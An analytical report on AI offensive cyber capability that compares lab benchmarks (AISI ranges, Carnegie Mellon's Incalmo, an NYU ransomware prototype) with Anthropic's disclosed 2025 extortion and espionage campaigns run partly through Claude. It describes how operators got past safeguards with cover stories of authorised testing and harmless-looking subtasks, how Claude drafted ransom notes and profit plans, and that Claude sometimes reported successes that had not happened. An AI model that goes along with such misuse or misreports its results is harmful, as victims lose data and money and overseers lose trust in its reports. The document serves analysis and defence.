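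In the same post, the size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. On CyberGym, Sonnet 4 found previously unknown vulnerabilities in about 2 percent of software projects and Sonnet 4.5 in 5 percent, a larger relative gain over a shorter time. Anthropic had assigned researchers to make Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and fixing flaws for defenders, so the rise does not come only from models becoming more capable overall.

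Anthropic made the claim after detecting both campaigns, and it was a measurement of the recent past. The October post's forecast was that progress "could become quite fast or usage could grow quite quickly", which no outcome could contradict.

### How long a task models can finish

AISI tracks progress by a model's time horizon, the length of hacking task it can complete 80 percent of the time. Unlike a success rate, this measure has no fixed ceiling at 100 percent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes the method. Evaluators estimate how long each task in a test suite would take a human expert, then calculate the horizon from the model's successes and failures across the suite. They timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5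 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models' results over time. A horizon that starts at *h* and doubles every *d* months reaches *h* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. Starting from 16 minutes, the horizon after a year is about 45 minutes if it doubles every eight months, and about 94 minutes if it doubles every 4.7 months.

AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* uses the eight-month figure. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. As of May, AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

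Other measurements support the faster estimate for the period before those two models. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that applies the same measure to software engineering tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested hacking tasks with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus's longer series, which goes back to 2019, gave 9.8 months.

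AISI's test suite is too easy to measure the full ability of the newest models. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps models comparable over time, but results under it understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

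AISI warned that its curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", so the eight-month figure was not a failed forecast. But anyone who used it as a forecast would have expected much slower progress than occurred. AISI made both estimates after Anthropic had detected the campaigns, so neither could have predicted them.

The 16-minute time horizon measures how long a model can work alone on one problem. Claude did not need to complete a whole intrusion in one unbroken run, because the espionage group's software split the work into small tasks that could be joined together, and people reviewed the results at intervals. Anyone who read the 16-minute figure as a limit on what an attacker could do with the model would have thought a campaign against thirty organisations was far out of reach.

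## Laboratory simulations of whole network breaches

In January 2025, about eight months before Anthropic detected the group behind the espionage campaign, a team from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic first posted results from tests of software that splits an attack into small tasks. Researchers at New York University (NYU) built a ransomware prototype later that year, and AISI ran models on its cyber ranges, "The Last Ones" and a harder successor called "Zero Energy". These experiments were closer to a real campaign than puzzles were, because the model had to carry out a series of steps towards something an attacker would want. They also made the attacker's job easier than it would be in a real campaign, in different ways.

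| Simulation | Size | Where the attack starts | Weaknesses | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon networks | 22 to 50 machines each | Outside the network | Known flaws and exposed passwords, planted by the researchers | None |
| NYU ransomware prototype | One machine at a time | On a machine already infected | None needed | None, though the researchers recorded the traces it left |
| "The Last Ones" (AISI) | About 20 machines in 4 subnetworks | Inside the network | Planted, in a fixed chain of 32 steps | None, and no penalty for setting off alarms |
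| "Zero Energy" (AISI) | Small, three separately run groups of systems | Inside the network, by mistake, without a login | None planted | Automatic protection on the machines, but no people responding |

### The Carnegie Mellon networks

In earlier studies, language models almost always attacked one computer at a time. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) reviews the systems that other researchers had built. Those from 2024, such as AutoAttacker and CyberSecEval 3, worked through several steps on a single machine. The only other attempt on a network that it lists is a preliminary 2025 case study by MITRE. *Incalmo* therefore appears to be the first systematic test of whether language models could re-enact a whole breach.

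The team put a layer of software called Incalmo between the model and the network. The model picks from five actions: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search a machine for useful information, and copy data out. Programs with no AI in them turn each choice into commands. If the model picks moving to another machine, for example, a program looks up which known flaws apply there and runs a matching exploit from a library. Incalmo also records every machine and password found so far, works out possible routes through the network, and keeps control of the machines already taken over.

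Anthropic summarised the first results in June 2025. Six models attacked ten networks of 25 to 50 machines. With Incalmo, they fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four. Without it, no model completed an attack, and the best result was a single file that Claude Sonnet 3.5 copied out of one network.

A longer version of the study, from late 2025, covers 40 networks. The researchers compared Incalmo with the best alternative they found, which gave the model a command line and instructions written with a security expert. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4 and had five tries of up to 75 minutes on each network.

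| Result with Claude Sonnet 4, out of 40 networks | Incalmo | Command line and expert instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Reached at least one valuable file or machine in any try | 37 | 3 |
| Reached at least one in all five tries | 28 | 0 |
| Reached at least half of them across the five tries | 21 | 0 |
| Reached all of them across the five tries | 9 | 0 |

Successful attacks with Incalmo took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. The researchers lead with the figure in the first row, which is a generous measure because stealing one file in one of five tries counts as a success. This version cites Anthropic's November report, so it came after both campaigns. Only the results from the ten networks could have served as a warning beforehand.

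To find out why models failed without Incalmo, the researchers went through the logs of the command-line system on the two networks where it had done best. Depending on the model, between 47 and 90 percent of its commands had nothing to do with a successful attack, such as guessing passwords or attacking services that had no flaw. Of the relevant commands, 6 to 41 percent contained mistakes, and an early mistake could keep the system from finding later steps in the attack. When the system got into a machine, it often repeated the original exploit for every command it ran there, which became less reliable with each additional machine.

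The model also accumulated a lot of text, reaching 54,000 tokens after 108 commands in one run. A single command had returned more than 30,000 characters of file locations. Singer and colleagues think this clutter probably made it hard for the model to keep to a plan. PentestGPT, which advises a human operator, made a stranger mistake and often suggested covering its tracks on the attacker's own computer.

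The researchers then removed parts of Incalmo to see which mattered. Without the five high-level actions, none of ten models succeeded on any of ten networks, even though they still had 19 smaller ready-made actions. Without direct access to the network record and the route planner, models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. Changing the model made less difference. With Incalmo intact, all ten models, including the small Claude Haiku 3.5, reached a target on at least six of the ten networks.

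Claude Sonnet 3.5 also failed on all three networks where the team had it carry out all five actions itself instead of using the ordinary programs. When the team replaced only one program at a time, the model could succeed, depending on which one. Much of the credit for the success therefore belongs to the people who wrote the programs. Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would need to add others to threaten real networks.

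This makes the study a good guide to one feature of the espionage campaign. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part of the operation and took the most human effort. A reader of the June 2025 summary would have expected this, and would also have expected a group able to build such a framework to get much more out of a model than its score on a bare command line suggested.

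Anyone relying on these simulations might have expected too many successful break-ins. The researchers checked that every one of their 40 networks had a working route to each target, which no real attacker can count on, and nobody was watching for intruders. The espionage group's few confirmed intrusions are not directly comparable, but one would expect a lower success rate when some targets have no easy way in and some have defenders.

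### The Equifax replica

One simulation was modeled on the network of Equifax, the American credit-reporting company, as described in a congressional report on its 2017 breach. It had 50 machines with the same layout, services and weaknesses. The real attackers got in through a web software flaw that had been public for two months. They found passwords stored as plain text on a web server, used them to reach the database servers, and copied data from 48 databases.

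With Incalmo, Sonnet 4 took a similar route. It first took over a web server that gave it no way further into the network, then tried the other one, found the passwords there and moved on to the databases. It copied data from all 48 in 54 minutes. In the first version of the study, all six models had at least partial success on this network with Incalmo.

Anthropic later repeated the attack with a newer model and no Incalmo. Given a command line and standard security tools, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine, decided the environment was too restricted and gave up without scanning the target. Sonnet 4.5 recognised the web software, recalled the 2017 flaw and wrote a working exploit without looking it up. Sonnet 4 had tried to write an exploit for the same software in one of the Carnegie Mellon runs and got it wrong. Sonnet 4.5 completed the attack in two of five tries, but it made no meaningful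 progress on five of nine networks without Incalmo.

Anthropic's announcement emphasized the success more. In a passage quoted in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026), the company wrote that Sonnet 4.5 could now steal all the simulated personal information in the Equifax replica, and that barriers to fairly autonomous attacks were "rapidly coming down". In the run it describes step by step, Anthropic credits the model with "2+ database files" out of 48, so the larger claim may refer to a different run.

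The Equifax breach is also a favourable test for models, because it is one of the best-known breaches in history and public training text will include many descriptions of the flaw behind it. Knowledge of old flaws still helps attackers, since many organisations are slow to install fixes. But two successes in five are weak evidence of how a model would perform against a network whose weaknesses nobody has written up.

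The "critical gap" in the Sonnet 4.5 system card probably comes from tests on the same networks. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic ran those tests with Carnegie Mellon, and the card's count of five unsolved networks out of nine matches the count above. The attack software that Anthropic removed for the tests was therefore presumably Incalmo, with which the older and weaker Sonnet 4 had reached a target on nearly every network. The gap existed for a model working from a bare command line, but attackers who wrote their own software could close part of it, as the first Carnegie Mellon results had shown before Anthropic published the card.

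### Ransomware that a model runs by itself

The Carnegie Mellon attacks ended once the data was out of the network. Much of the work in an extortion case comes after that, and an NYU study from August 2025 tested that part. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) built a program that carries instructions in ordinary English instead of the finished attack code found in traditional ransomware. Once on a victim's machine, the program prompts a language model to write the code it needs, runs it, and has the model check the result and correct its mistakes.

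The program works in four phases, with no human intervention after launch. It lists what is on the machine, picks out the sensitive files, locks, steals or destroys them, and writes a ransom note that refers to the victim's own files. The team tested it in environments representing a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, and concluded that open-source models could write working parts and run the whole sequence. The models refused a few tasks.

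The researchers assumed that the program was already on the machine and could reach a model over the internet. Their "whole sequence" leaves out how it got there, how it might gain higher privileges, avoid security software or spread to other machines, and how the criminals would negotiate and collect the money. The study therefore covers almost none of what the Carnegie Mellon team tested.

The study's prototype sorted files and wrote demands without a person, two tasks that Anthropic's system cards left out. The study can't count as a forecast of the extortion case, because Anthropic had already discovered it. But it is useful as independent evidence that weaker, freely available models could do this part of the job, since the researchers could not see Anthropic's records.

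The paper was less accurate about how criminals would carry out such attacks. Raz and colleagues used only open-source models, partly because commercial providers block such requests and suspend the accounts that make them. GTG-2002, the criminal in the extortion case, used a commercial product anyway. The researchers also imagined an attacker who starts the program and leaves it alone, but in Anthropic's account a person directed the extortion campaign throughout. They expected automation to let criminals pursue victims who were previously not worth the effort. That may be happening, but demands of more than $500,000 do not suggest small victims.

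CyberScoop compared the espionage group's framework to the NYU prototype. It said the prototype used a publicly available version of ChatGPT, but the paper mentions only open-source models. In both systems, software gives a model one small task after another. However, people reviewed Claude's work during the espionage operation, which also depended on breaking into organisations, a step the prototype never had to perform.

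### AISI's 32-step corporate attack

"The Last Ones" is the better test of how far a model gets through a network without help, because AISI gives models no equivalent of Incalmo's ready-made attack actions. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the whole attack, averaged 22.

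Mythos Preview's results were more uneven than the averages suggest. It completed roughly 220 steps in ten attempts, 96 of them in its three complete runs. The other seven runs averaged just under 18 steps, not much better than Opus 4.6. The model either got past the difficult middle of the attack and then usually finished, or stalled about where Opus 4.6 did.

According to AISI, by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved the range in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved it in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also finished "Cooling Tower", a range that imitates industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its attempts did not test what it could do with industrial equipment. In July, The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*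 reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing all of "The Last Ones".

The models on sale during the 2025 campaigns did much worse, although AISI's published figures only allow an estimate. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 got about as far as GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that stalled after step 11. That suggests Opus 4.5 completed roughly a third of the attack, at about $85 per run. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, after both campaigns, so the attackers' model was probably no better.

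Someone who had seen such results in 2025 would have expected an agent to get stuck early, even in a small network with no defenders. That forecast would have been fair for an agent working alone, but misleading about the espionage campaign, where people could get a stalled agent moving again. AISI notes that its step counts do not show whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. A human operator can help with either problem.

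Real attackers also may not need to complete every step. "The Last Ones" ends in a full takeover of the network, but a spy could find a useful mailbox halfway through, and an extortionist needs only enough files to make a threat. A run that stops at step 16 does not complete the range, but the same progress in a company's network could be a serious breach.

### A defended network in late 2026

AISI warned in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. It then spent five months on "Zero Energy", a range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped with the work, and the NCSC helped review the security design. The simulated company has separate office, management and research systems, with protective software running on the machines. The model has to take administrator control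 of the research systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that AISI planted no route for the model to find, unlike in "The Last Ones".

AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardened cyber range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike most official forecasts about AI and hacking, this one was specific enough to be tested, and it was wrong. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly mastered "The Last Ones", never solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. It also reports that the models ran experiments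 and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

The models succeeded partly because a fault in the simulated router let them reach protected internal services directly, when they were supposed to break into outward-facing machines first. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

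AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. No security team was monitoring the network, and Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI expected the models to do better with more money, better software or a person steering them, but it did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

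## The data-extortion campaign disclosed in August 2025

The criminal behind the data-extortion campaign directed Claude Code from finding victims to demanding ransom. AISI's ranges, by contrast, measure how far a model gets alone. Nearly everything public about the campaign comes from Anthropic's August 2025 report, which describes Claude's part in far more detail than the criminal's.

### The victims, the dates and the money

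According to Anthropic, the criminal, GTG-2002, found targets by scanning the internet for weak systems and searching public sources, rather than working from a list of organisations. The victims were therefore varied, and included religious institutions, a defence contractor and a financial institution. The stolen material included social security numbers, bank details, patient records and documents covered by American arms-export rules.

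Anthropic counted at least 17 organisations as "potentially" affected. Elsewhere it says that Claude extracted data from several victims, but it does not say how many. Press accounts dropped the word "potentially". Gizmodo's *Chatbot’s Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers* refers to "17 victim companies", and OODA Loop's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, a brief that relays an interview in The Verge, refers to "hacked parties".

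The length of the campaign is also uncertain. Anthropic said the criminal reached the 17 organisations "in just the last month", but Gizmodo reported that the operation lasted over three months. Both can be true if the criminal reached most of the victims near the end.

If Gizmodo's longer figure of more than three months is right, the criminal would have started with a model older than Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, most likely Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic (2025) wrote in its summary for general readers that it banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation, and it later dated its findings to June. A campaign of that length that ended in June must have begun by the end of March, and Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 came out on 22 May. Gizmodo does not explain where its figure came from, so the use of an older model is only a possibility.

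Anthropic's opening summary describes demands "occasionally exceeding $500,000", but its detailed account gives a range of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. The company did not explain this small difference. More importantly, it did not report any payments. Gizmodo called the scheme the most profitable AI-assisted one to date, but also wrote that it was unclear how much the hacker had extorted or how many firms had paid. Seventeen payments of $75,000, the bottom of the range, would total less than $1.3 million, and the victims may have paid nothing.

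### The standing instructions

Claude Code can read a file of standing instructions from its user. The criminal's file contained a cover story about testing networks under support contracts, a set of attack methods and rules for deciding which targets to pursue first. Anthropic published a simulated version of the file, which also includes a seven-step checklist for new networks and instructions to keep logs.

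The file is the best available evidence of what the criminal knew. Someone who can list which techniques to try on an unfamiliar network, and in what order, understands a good deal about hacking, unless they copied the list or had Claude draft it. Anthropic played down the file's importance, calling it "simply a preferential guide", and credited Claude with deciding how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the demands.

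That fits Anthropic's description of the criminal as sophisticated. According to OODA Loop, Anthropic's Jacob Klein similarly told The Verge that a sophisticated actor could now do alone what would once have taken a team. So the campaign is weak evidence that AI turns beginners into hackers, though Anthropic wrote that Claude lowered the technical barrier to making malware.

The file also gave Claude a plan it could refer to at every step, whereas models in the May 2025 tests had to form their own plan and often lost track of it.

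### Who did what

Anthropic described the campaign in five phases and ended each description with a note on the AI's role. It wrote no such notes on the criminal's role, so parts of the right-hand column below are inferences from those descriptions.

| Stage | What Claude Code did | What the criminal did, or probably did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Scanned thousands of remote-access gateways and wrote scripts that sorted the results by country and technology | Set the aim and the rules for ranking targets |
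| Breaking in and moving through networks | Mapped networks, found the central servers, collected passwords and advised on gaining higher privileges | Directed each intrusion while it was under way, perhaps with some passwords already in hand |
| Making malware | Disguised existing tools, wrote new networking code and proposed alternatives when a disguise failed | Asked for the disguises and probably tested them |
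| Taking and sorting data | Extracted records from several organisations and organised them for profit | Decided to make money from the data by threatening to publish it |
| Extortion | Worked out amounts, wrote ransom notes and listed other ways to profit | Probably chose among the options and dealt with the victims |

Anthropic says Claude gave "real-time assistance" during the break-ins, which implies that the criminal was at the keyboard. But in one simulated work summary, the user has turned off Claude Code's usual requests for confirmation, which suggests longer stretches without supervision. Neither detail shows how many commands Claude ran between instructions.

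### Whether Claude ran the operation

On the day Anthropic published the case, Klein said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop. But eleven weeks later, in its report on the espionage campaign, Anthropic wrote that people in the earlier case had "remained very much in the loop directing operations" and that the intrusions had begun with compromised VPNs, which let staff connect to an office network from outside.

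The two descriptions can both be true, since "end-to-end" can mean that Claude had a part in every stage while a person directed each one. But most people who read Klein's remark in August would have pictured an agent working largely by itself.

Anthropic gave no new figures in November that would explain the change. It estimated Claude's share of the work in the espionage campaign and counted the decisions left to people, but it has published neither number for the extortion case. The comparison had changed. In August the extortion case was Anthropic's most striking example of an AI-run attack, and by November it was the earlier case that made the espionage campaign look like an escalation.

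In November, Anthropic presented the espionage campaign as much more autonomous than this one, but one detail runs against that ranking. Anthropic said in August that Claude decided which data to steal in the extortion campaign, whereas people made the final decisions about what to take in the espionage campaign. The August wording may have been loose, or an extortionist may care less than a spy about exactly which files are stolen. In either case, the share of work an agent does is separate from the importance of its decisions, and Anthropic's accounts of this case measure neither.

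Most of the details in the August report support the November description. The criminal wrote down the methods in advance, got help during live intrusions and asked for particular disguises. For comparison with benchmarks, the campaign is safest to treat as a capable person working with an agent.

### Sorting records, setting prices and writing demands

Once the criminal had the data, Claude did the non-technical work of going through files from several organisations and extracting thousands of individual records containing identifiers, addresses, financial details and medical information. It then organised them by how the criminal might make money from them.

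Searching stolen data for valuable material is tedious for a person because most of what a company stores is worthless to a thief, and extortion gangs often skip it. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, note that the gangs use fairly simple methods to decide what to release and often threaten to publish several gigabytes of data that may or may not be sensitive.

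Claude also read the victims' financial records to judge how much to demand. Anthropic wrote that Claude was "calculating optimal ransom amounts", but the optimal amount depends on what victims will pay, and Anthropic reported no payments. A balance sheet shows how much money an organisation has, but whether its directors will pay depends on their lawyers, their insurers and how much they fear publicity. The stolen files may contain little about these factors.

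The extortion notes contained exact financial figures, employee counts and threats based on the regulations in the victim's industry. They set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that grew over time. In Anthropic's simulated note to a defence manufacturer, the attacker threatens to inform export regulators, competitors and newspapers, and describes the demand as a fraction of what the company would otherwise lose. Writing such a note requires knowing who could punish the victim and for what, which a model can learn from ordinary legal and business texts.

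Claude also drew up what Anthropic calls "profit plans", which set out several ways to make money from the same theft. Besides blackmailing the organisation, the criminal could sell the data or extort the people whose records it contained. The simulated plan, for an organisation with donors, covers threats to publish salaries, the sale of donor details and demands on individual large donors. It recommends extorting the organisation first and keeping the other options as fallbacks, and it includes a probability of success and a "guaranteed" revenue figure. If Claude's real plans had such numbers, they were probably guesses. Anthropic published only simulated notes and plans, which show what kind of work Claude did but reveal little about how well it did it.

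Carlini and colleagues' formula for the value of an attack helps explain why this stage might matter. The value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a way in. Attackers have usually had to choose between a tailored attack on one rich target and a generic attack on thousands, because tailoring takes people's time. If a model does the reading and writing, one person can tailor a demand to each of many victims. The extortion case looks like an early example, with one criminal and a separate note for each organisation.

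Nobody outside the campaign knows whether a demand that quotes the victim's own accounts brings in more money than a generic one. Anthropic gave no estimate of how long the criminal would have needed to read the stolen data by hand.

### Why benchmarks leave this work out

None of the cyber tests in Anthropic's May 2025 system card required a model to read stolen files for profit. Other cyber benchmarks have the same gap, partly because of how evaluators score them. Evaluators can check a puzzle's flag against a known answer, but they can judge a ransom amount only by whether a victim pays it, which a laboratory test can't show.

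Evaluators also design cyber tests to detect rare skills, and language models already summarise accounts and write firm letters for legitimate customers every day. The NYU ransomware prototype supports the view that a special test would only confirm what everyone knows, since freely available models could sort files and write notes. But a skill that is common among models can still be scarce for a criminal, who may be working alone with files from 17 organisations. Google's security experts had also estimated that the final stage was one of the more expensive parts of an attack.

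Realistic material is also hard to get, because companies do not publish their private files. Carlini and colleagues used half a million emails, public since 2002, from 150 employees of the American energy company Enron. They knew of no comparable collection of personal photos, so they used 540 that one of them had taken on a phone.

Their experiments show that evaluators can score at least the sorting. They compared language models with conventional software that searches for sensitive data. The conventional tool found slightly more than 300 passwords in the emails, and just under 70 percent of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95 percent of what it flagged was correct. Processing the collection cost roughly $60 to $100 with the language model and $1.50 with the conventional tool.

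The gap was wider in other languages. When the researchers translated a sample of 1,000 documents, the older tool found only 21 passwords in each of the Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin versions, while the model's count varied by no more than 6 percent. This difference would matter to an extortionist with victims in several countries.

The researchers then tried something that conventional software cannot do. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. It correctly inferred that one trader was having an affair with a coworker, based on mentions of groceries and errands with one correspondent and secret meetings with another. No other model they tried did this reliably, and running Claude over the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. Finding one affair in a famous archive is weak evidence of a general ability,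 but it is closer to what the criminal needed than any result in the system card.

The paper by Carlini and colleagues, published in May 2025 before Anthropic had identified the extortion activity, also predicted that attackers would tailor ransom demands to the contents of each machine they broke into. Few forecasts about AI and hacking were as specific or as close to what happened. However, the researchers mostly had in mind owners of personal computers, attacked thousands at a time. GTG-2002 targeted organisations and demanded six-figure or nearly six-figure sums, which makes an expensive model easier to afford. One of the eight researchers worked at Anthropic, so the idea was familiar inside the company even though its cyber tests did not cover it.

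### What the May tests would have led people to expect

The scanning was unsurprising. Skipping part of a network, as Sonnet 4 did in one of Irregular's tests, can make a model fail the whole challenge, but a criminal who scans thousands of gateways and will attack any weak one loses almost nothing by missing some. Anthropic reported "high success rates" in identifying vulnerable systems but gave no number.

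The break-ins match the tests less well than they first appear to. Opus 4 did best on web challenges, which might have suggested attacks through flawed websites. But according to Anthropic's November account, the criminal got in through compromised VPNs, and one of the simulated summaries mentions access details that the user had supplied. If the criminal already had working passwords for some victims, Claude needed no exploit to get into those networks. A correct prediction of break-ins based on the web scores may therefore have relied on a skill Claude didn't need.

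Anthropic had reported trouble with long plans, but this would have mattered less inside the networks because the criminal could redirect a stalled agent. One simulated summary mentions abandoned targets and a request to repair attack tools. If it reflects the real records, the criminal also met obstacles and sometimes moved on to another target. An opportunistic thief loses only a little time on such failures, though each one counted against the model in the tests.

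The suite did not test whether models could hide malware from security software, so it gave no guidance on malware. When its first disguises failed, Claude tried new ones, much as a programmer debugs code, which is a task Anthropic sells Claude Code for. Anthropic did not report how often the disguised tools escaped detection, so the case does not show that Claude was good at hiding them.

Sorting the stolen files and writing the ransom notes were the most predictable parts of the campaign, given evidence from outside the cyber tests. In January 2024, the NCSC expected AI to help attackers find valuable files. People were also already using chatbots to summarise long documents and draft difficult letters, and the criminal used Claude for similar tasks.

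The number of organisations was harder to foresee, because no test measured how many victims one person could handle at once. That number has since grown. In September 2026 Anthropic described operators who give an agent a general goal, such as collecting data from a broad set of targets, and leave it to work out the details in systems the operators often do not understand. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Anthropic wrote that AI agents did nearly all of the work. Another criminal sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of one victim's data. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid in that case either.

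## The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025. The group behind it, GTG-1002, had built software that continued an attack once an operator entered a target, whereas the extortionist had directed Claude Code through each intrusion. In The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025), Anthropic's Jacob Klein said the attacks started "literally with the click of a button" and involved little human interaction afterwards.

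Anthropic published its report on 13 November. Logan Graham leads the company's Frontier Red Team, which studies how its models could be misused. He testified under oath to two House subcommittees on 17 December, and the transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), contains several details that Anthropic had left out in November.

### Detection and the ten-day investigation

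According to Graham's written statement, Anthropic discovered the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' "first confirmed offensive activity", so the earliest confirmed attack happened around the beginning of September. One of Anthropic's automated systems for spotting suspicious activity raised an alert, and staff investigated. Over the next ten days they banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They also used Claude extensively to analyse the data.

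If those dates are right, the confirmed attacks lasted three and a half weeks at most. The group must have started earlier, because it had to build its software first. Anthropic has not said when that work began or whether the group used Claude for it.

Representative Seth Magaziner asked Graham why detection had taken two weeks. Part of the answer was that the operators had passed the work off as authorised security testing and split it into parts that each looked harmless.

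### The six phases

Anthropic divided the campaign into six phases and described the roles of Claude and the operators in each.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and entered them into the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Catalogued each target's systems and login methods and looked for possible weaknesses | Set the task and reviewed the findings |
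| Finding and testing vulnerabilities | Researched weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested it and reported the results | Approved the move to active exploitation |
| Collecting passwords and moving through the network | Gathered passwords and certificates, worked out what each one opened and mapped the internal network | Reviewed what Claude had collected and authorised its use on especially sensitive systems |
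| Collecting and sorting data | Searched databases, extracted records and ranked them by intelligence value | Made the final decision on what to take and keep |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole attack as it went along | Used the records to plan what to do next |

Claude worked on several targets at once during reconnaissance and kept information about each one separate. In one of the successful intrusions, it mapped the victim's internal network and identified the most valuable systems, including databases. For other targets, it catalogued hundreds of services.

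Anthropic considered data collection the most autonomous phase. At one technology company, the operators directed Claude to search the databases by itself and identify proprietary information. Claude extracted passwords, system settings and sensitive operational data from other victims without detailed instructions.

### Where people approved the next step

Anthropic's report gives approximate times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it to get in, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours inside a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on the results. If those times are typical, one person could have run several intrusions at once, because each needed only a few minutes of attention every few hours.

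Klein and Graham both estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. Neither explained how Anthropic arrived at that number. It may be based on the November report's estimate that humans did 10 to 20 percent of the total effort, since if one person did 10 percent of the work, the whole job would take ten people.

The operator gave these approvals later in the process than one might expect. In the first example, Claude had tested its exploit against the target's systems before the operator gave permission to attack. In the second, Claude had logged in with stolen credentials, created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results before the operator approved the "final exfiltration targets". The operator was apparently deciding which of the copied data to keep or pass on. Unless Claude had downloaded the data only to another machine inside the victim's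 network, the data had left that network before the operator approved its exfiltration.

Approval points give only partial protection, because an agent that has to ask before some steps can still do a lot of damage between them.

The number of approvals is less certain. Anthropic estimated four to six decision points per "hacking campaign", which probably means the attack on one organisation, since Anthropic also wrote that operators began "campaigns" by entering a target. At that rate, thirty complete attacks would have required 120 to 180 decisions. The real total was probably much lower, because most attacks never got as far as stealing passwords or data.

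The operators also checked Claude's results. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that, besides telling Claude to continue or stop, they sometimes asked it whether it was sure. They needed to, because Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened.

Some of these approvals seem to have become less common since. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report that in most of the operations it had disrupted, people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. It did not mention anyone approving the steps in between, although a one-sentence summary could easily omit such approvals.

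### Several agents, shared records and other teams

According to Anthropic, the group's attack framework broke an intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and gave each job to a separate Claude sub-agent. Each sub-agent saw its own task but not the wider purpose. Graham added in December that the operators had created many accounts and used them to run separate instances of Claude on different parts of the work and different targets.

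The framework connected these agents to ordinary security tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to other software that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. This let Claude run commands on other machines, operate a web browser, analyse code and check whether an exploit had worked. Anthropic wrote that the group put its development effort into this kind of integration rather than new attack methods.

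It's unclear what directed the sub-agents. Anthropic first described Claude as the orchestration system that divided up the attack, but in the next paragraph described it as an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system, whose "orchestration logic" tracked progress and moved the attack from one phase to the next. Perhaps Claude planned the small jobs while conventional software managed the sequence. A benchmark of the model alone would be a better guide to the campaign if Claude did the planning than if the group's programmers wrote most of the plan into the software, as the Carnegie Mellon researchers did with Incalmo.

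Claude also kept written records of the services it had discovered, the passwords and data it had collected, the techniques it had used and how far each attack had progressed. The operators could therefore pause for several days and resume without reconstructing what had happened, and one operator could take over from another.

Keeping records probably helped the models with long plans, a known weakness, because an agent could read a file of what it had already tried instead of holding the whole attack in its working memory. Anthropic did not measure how much the records helped.

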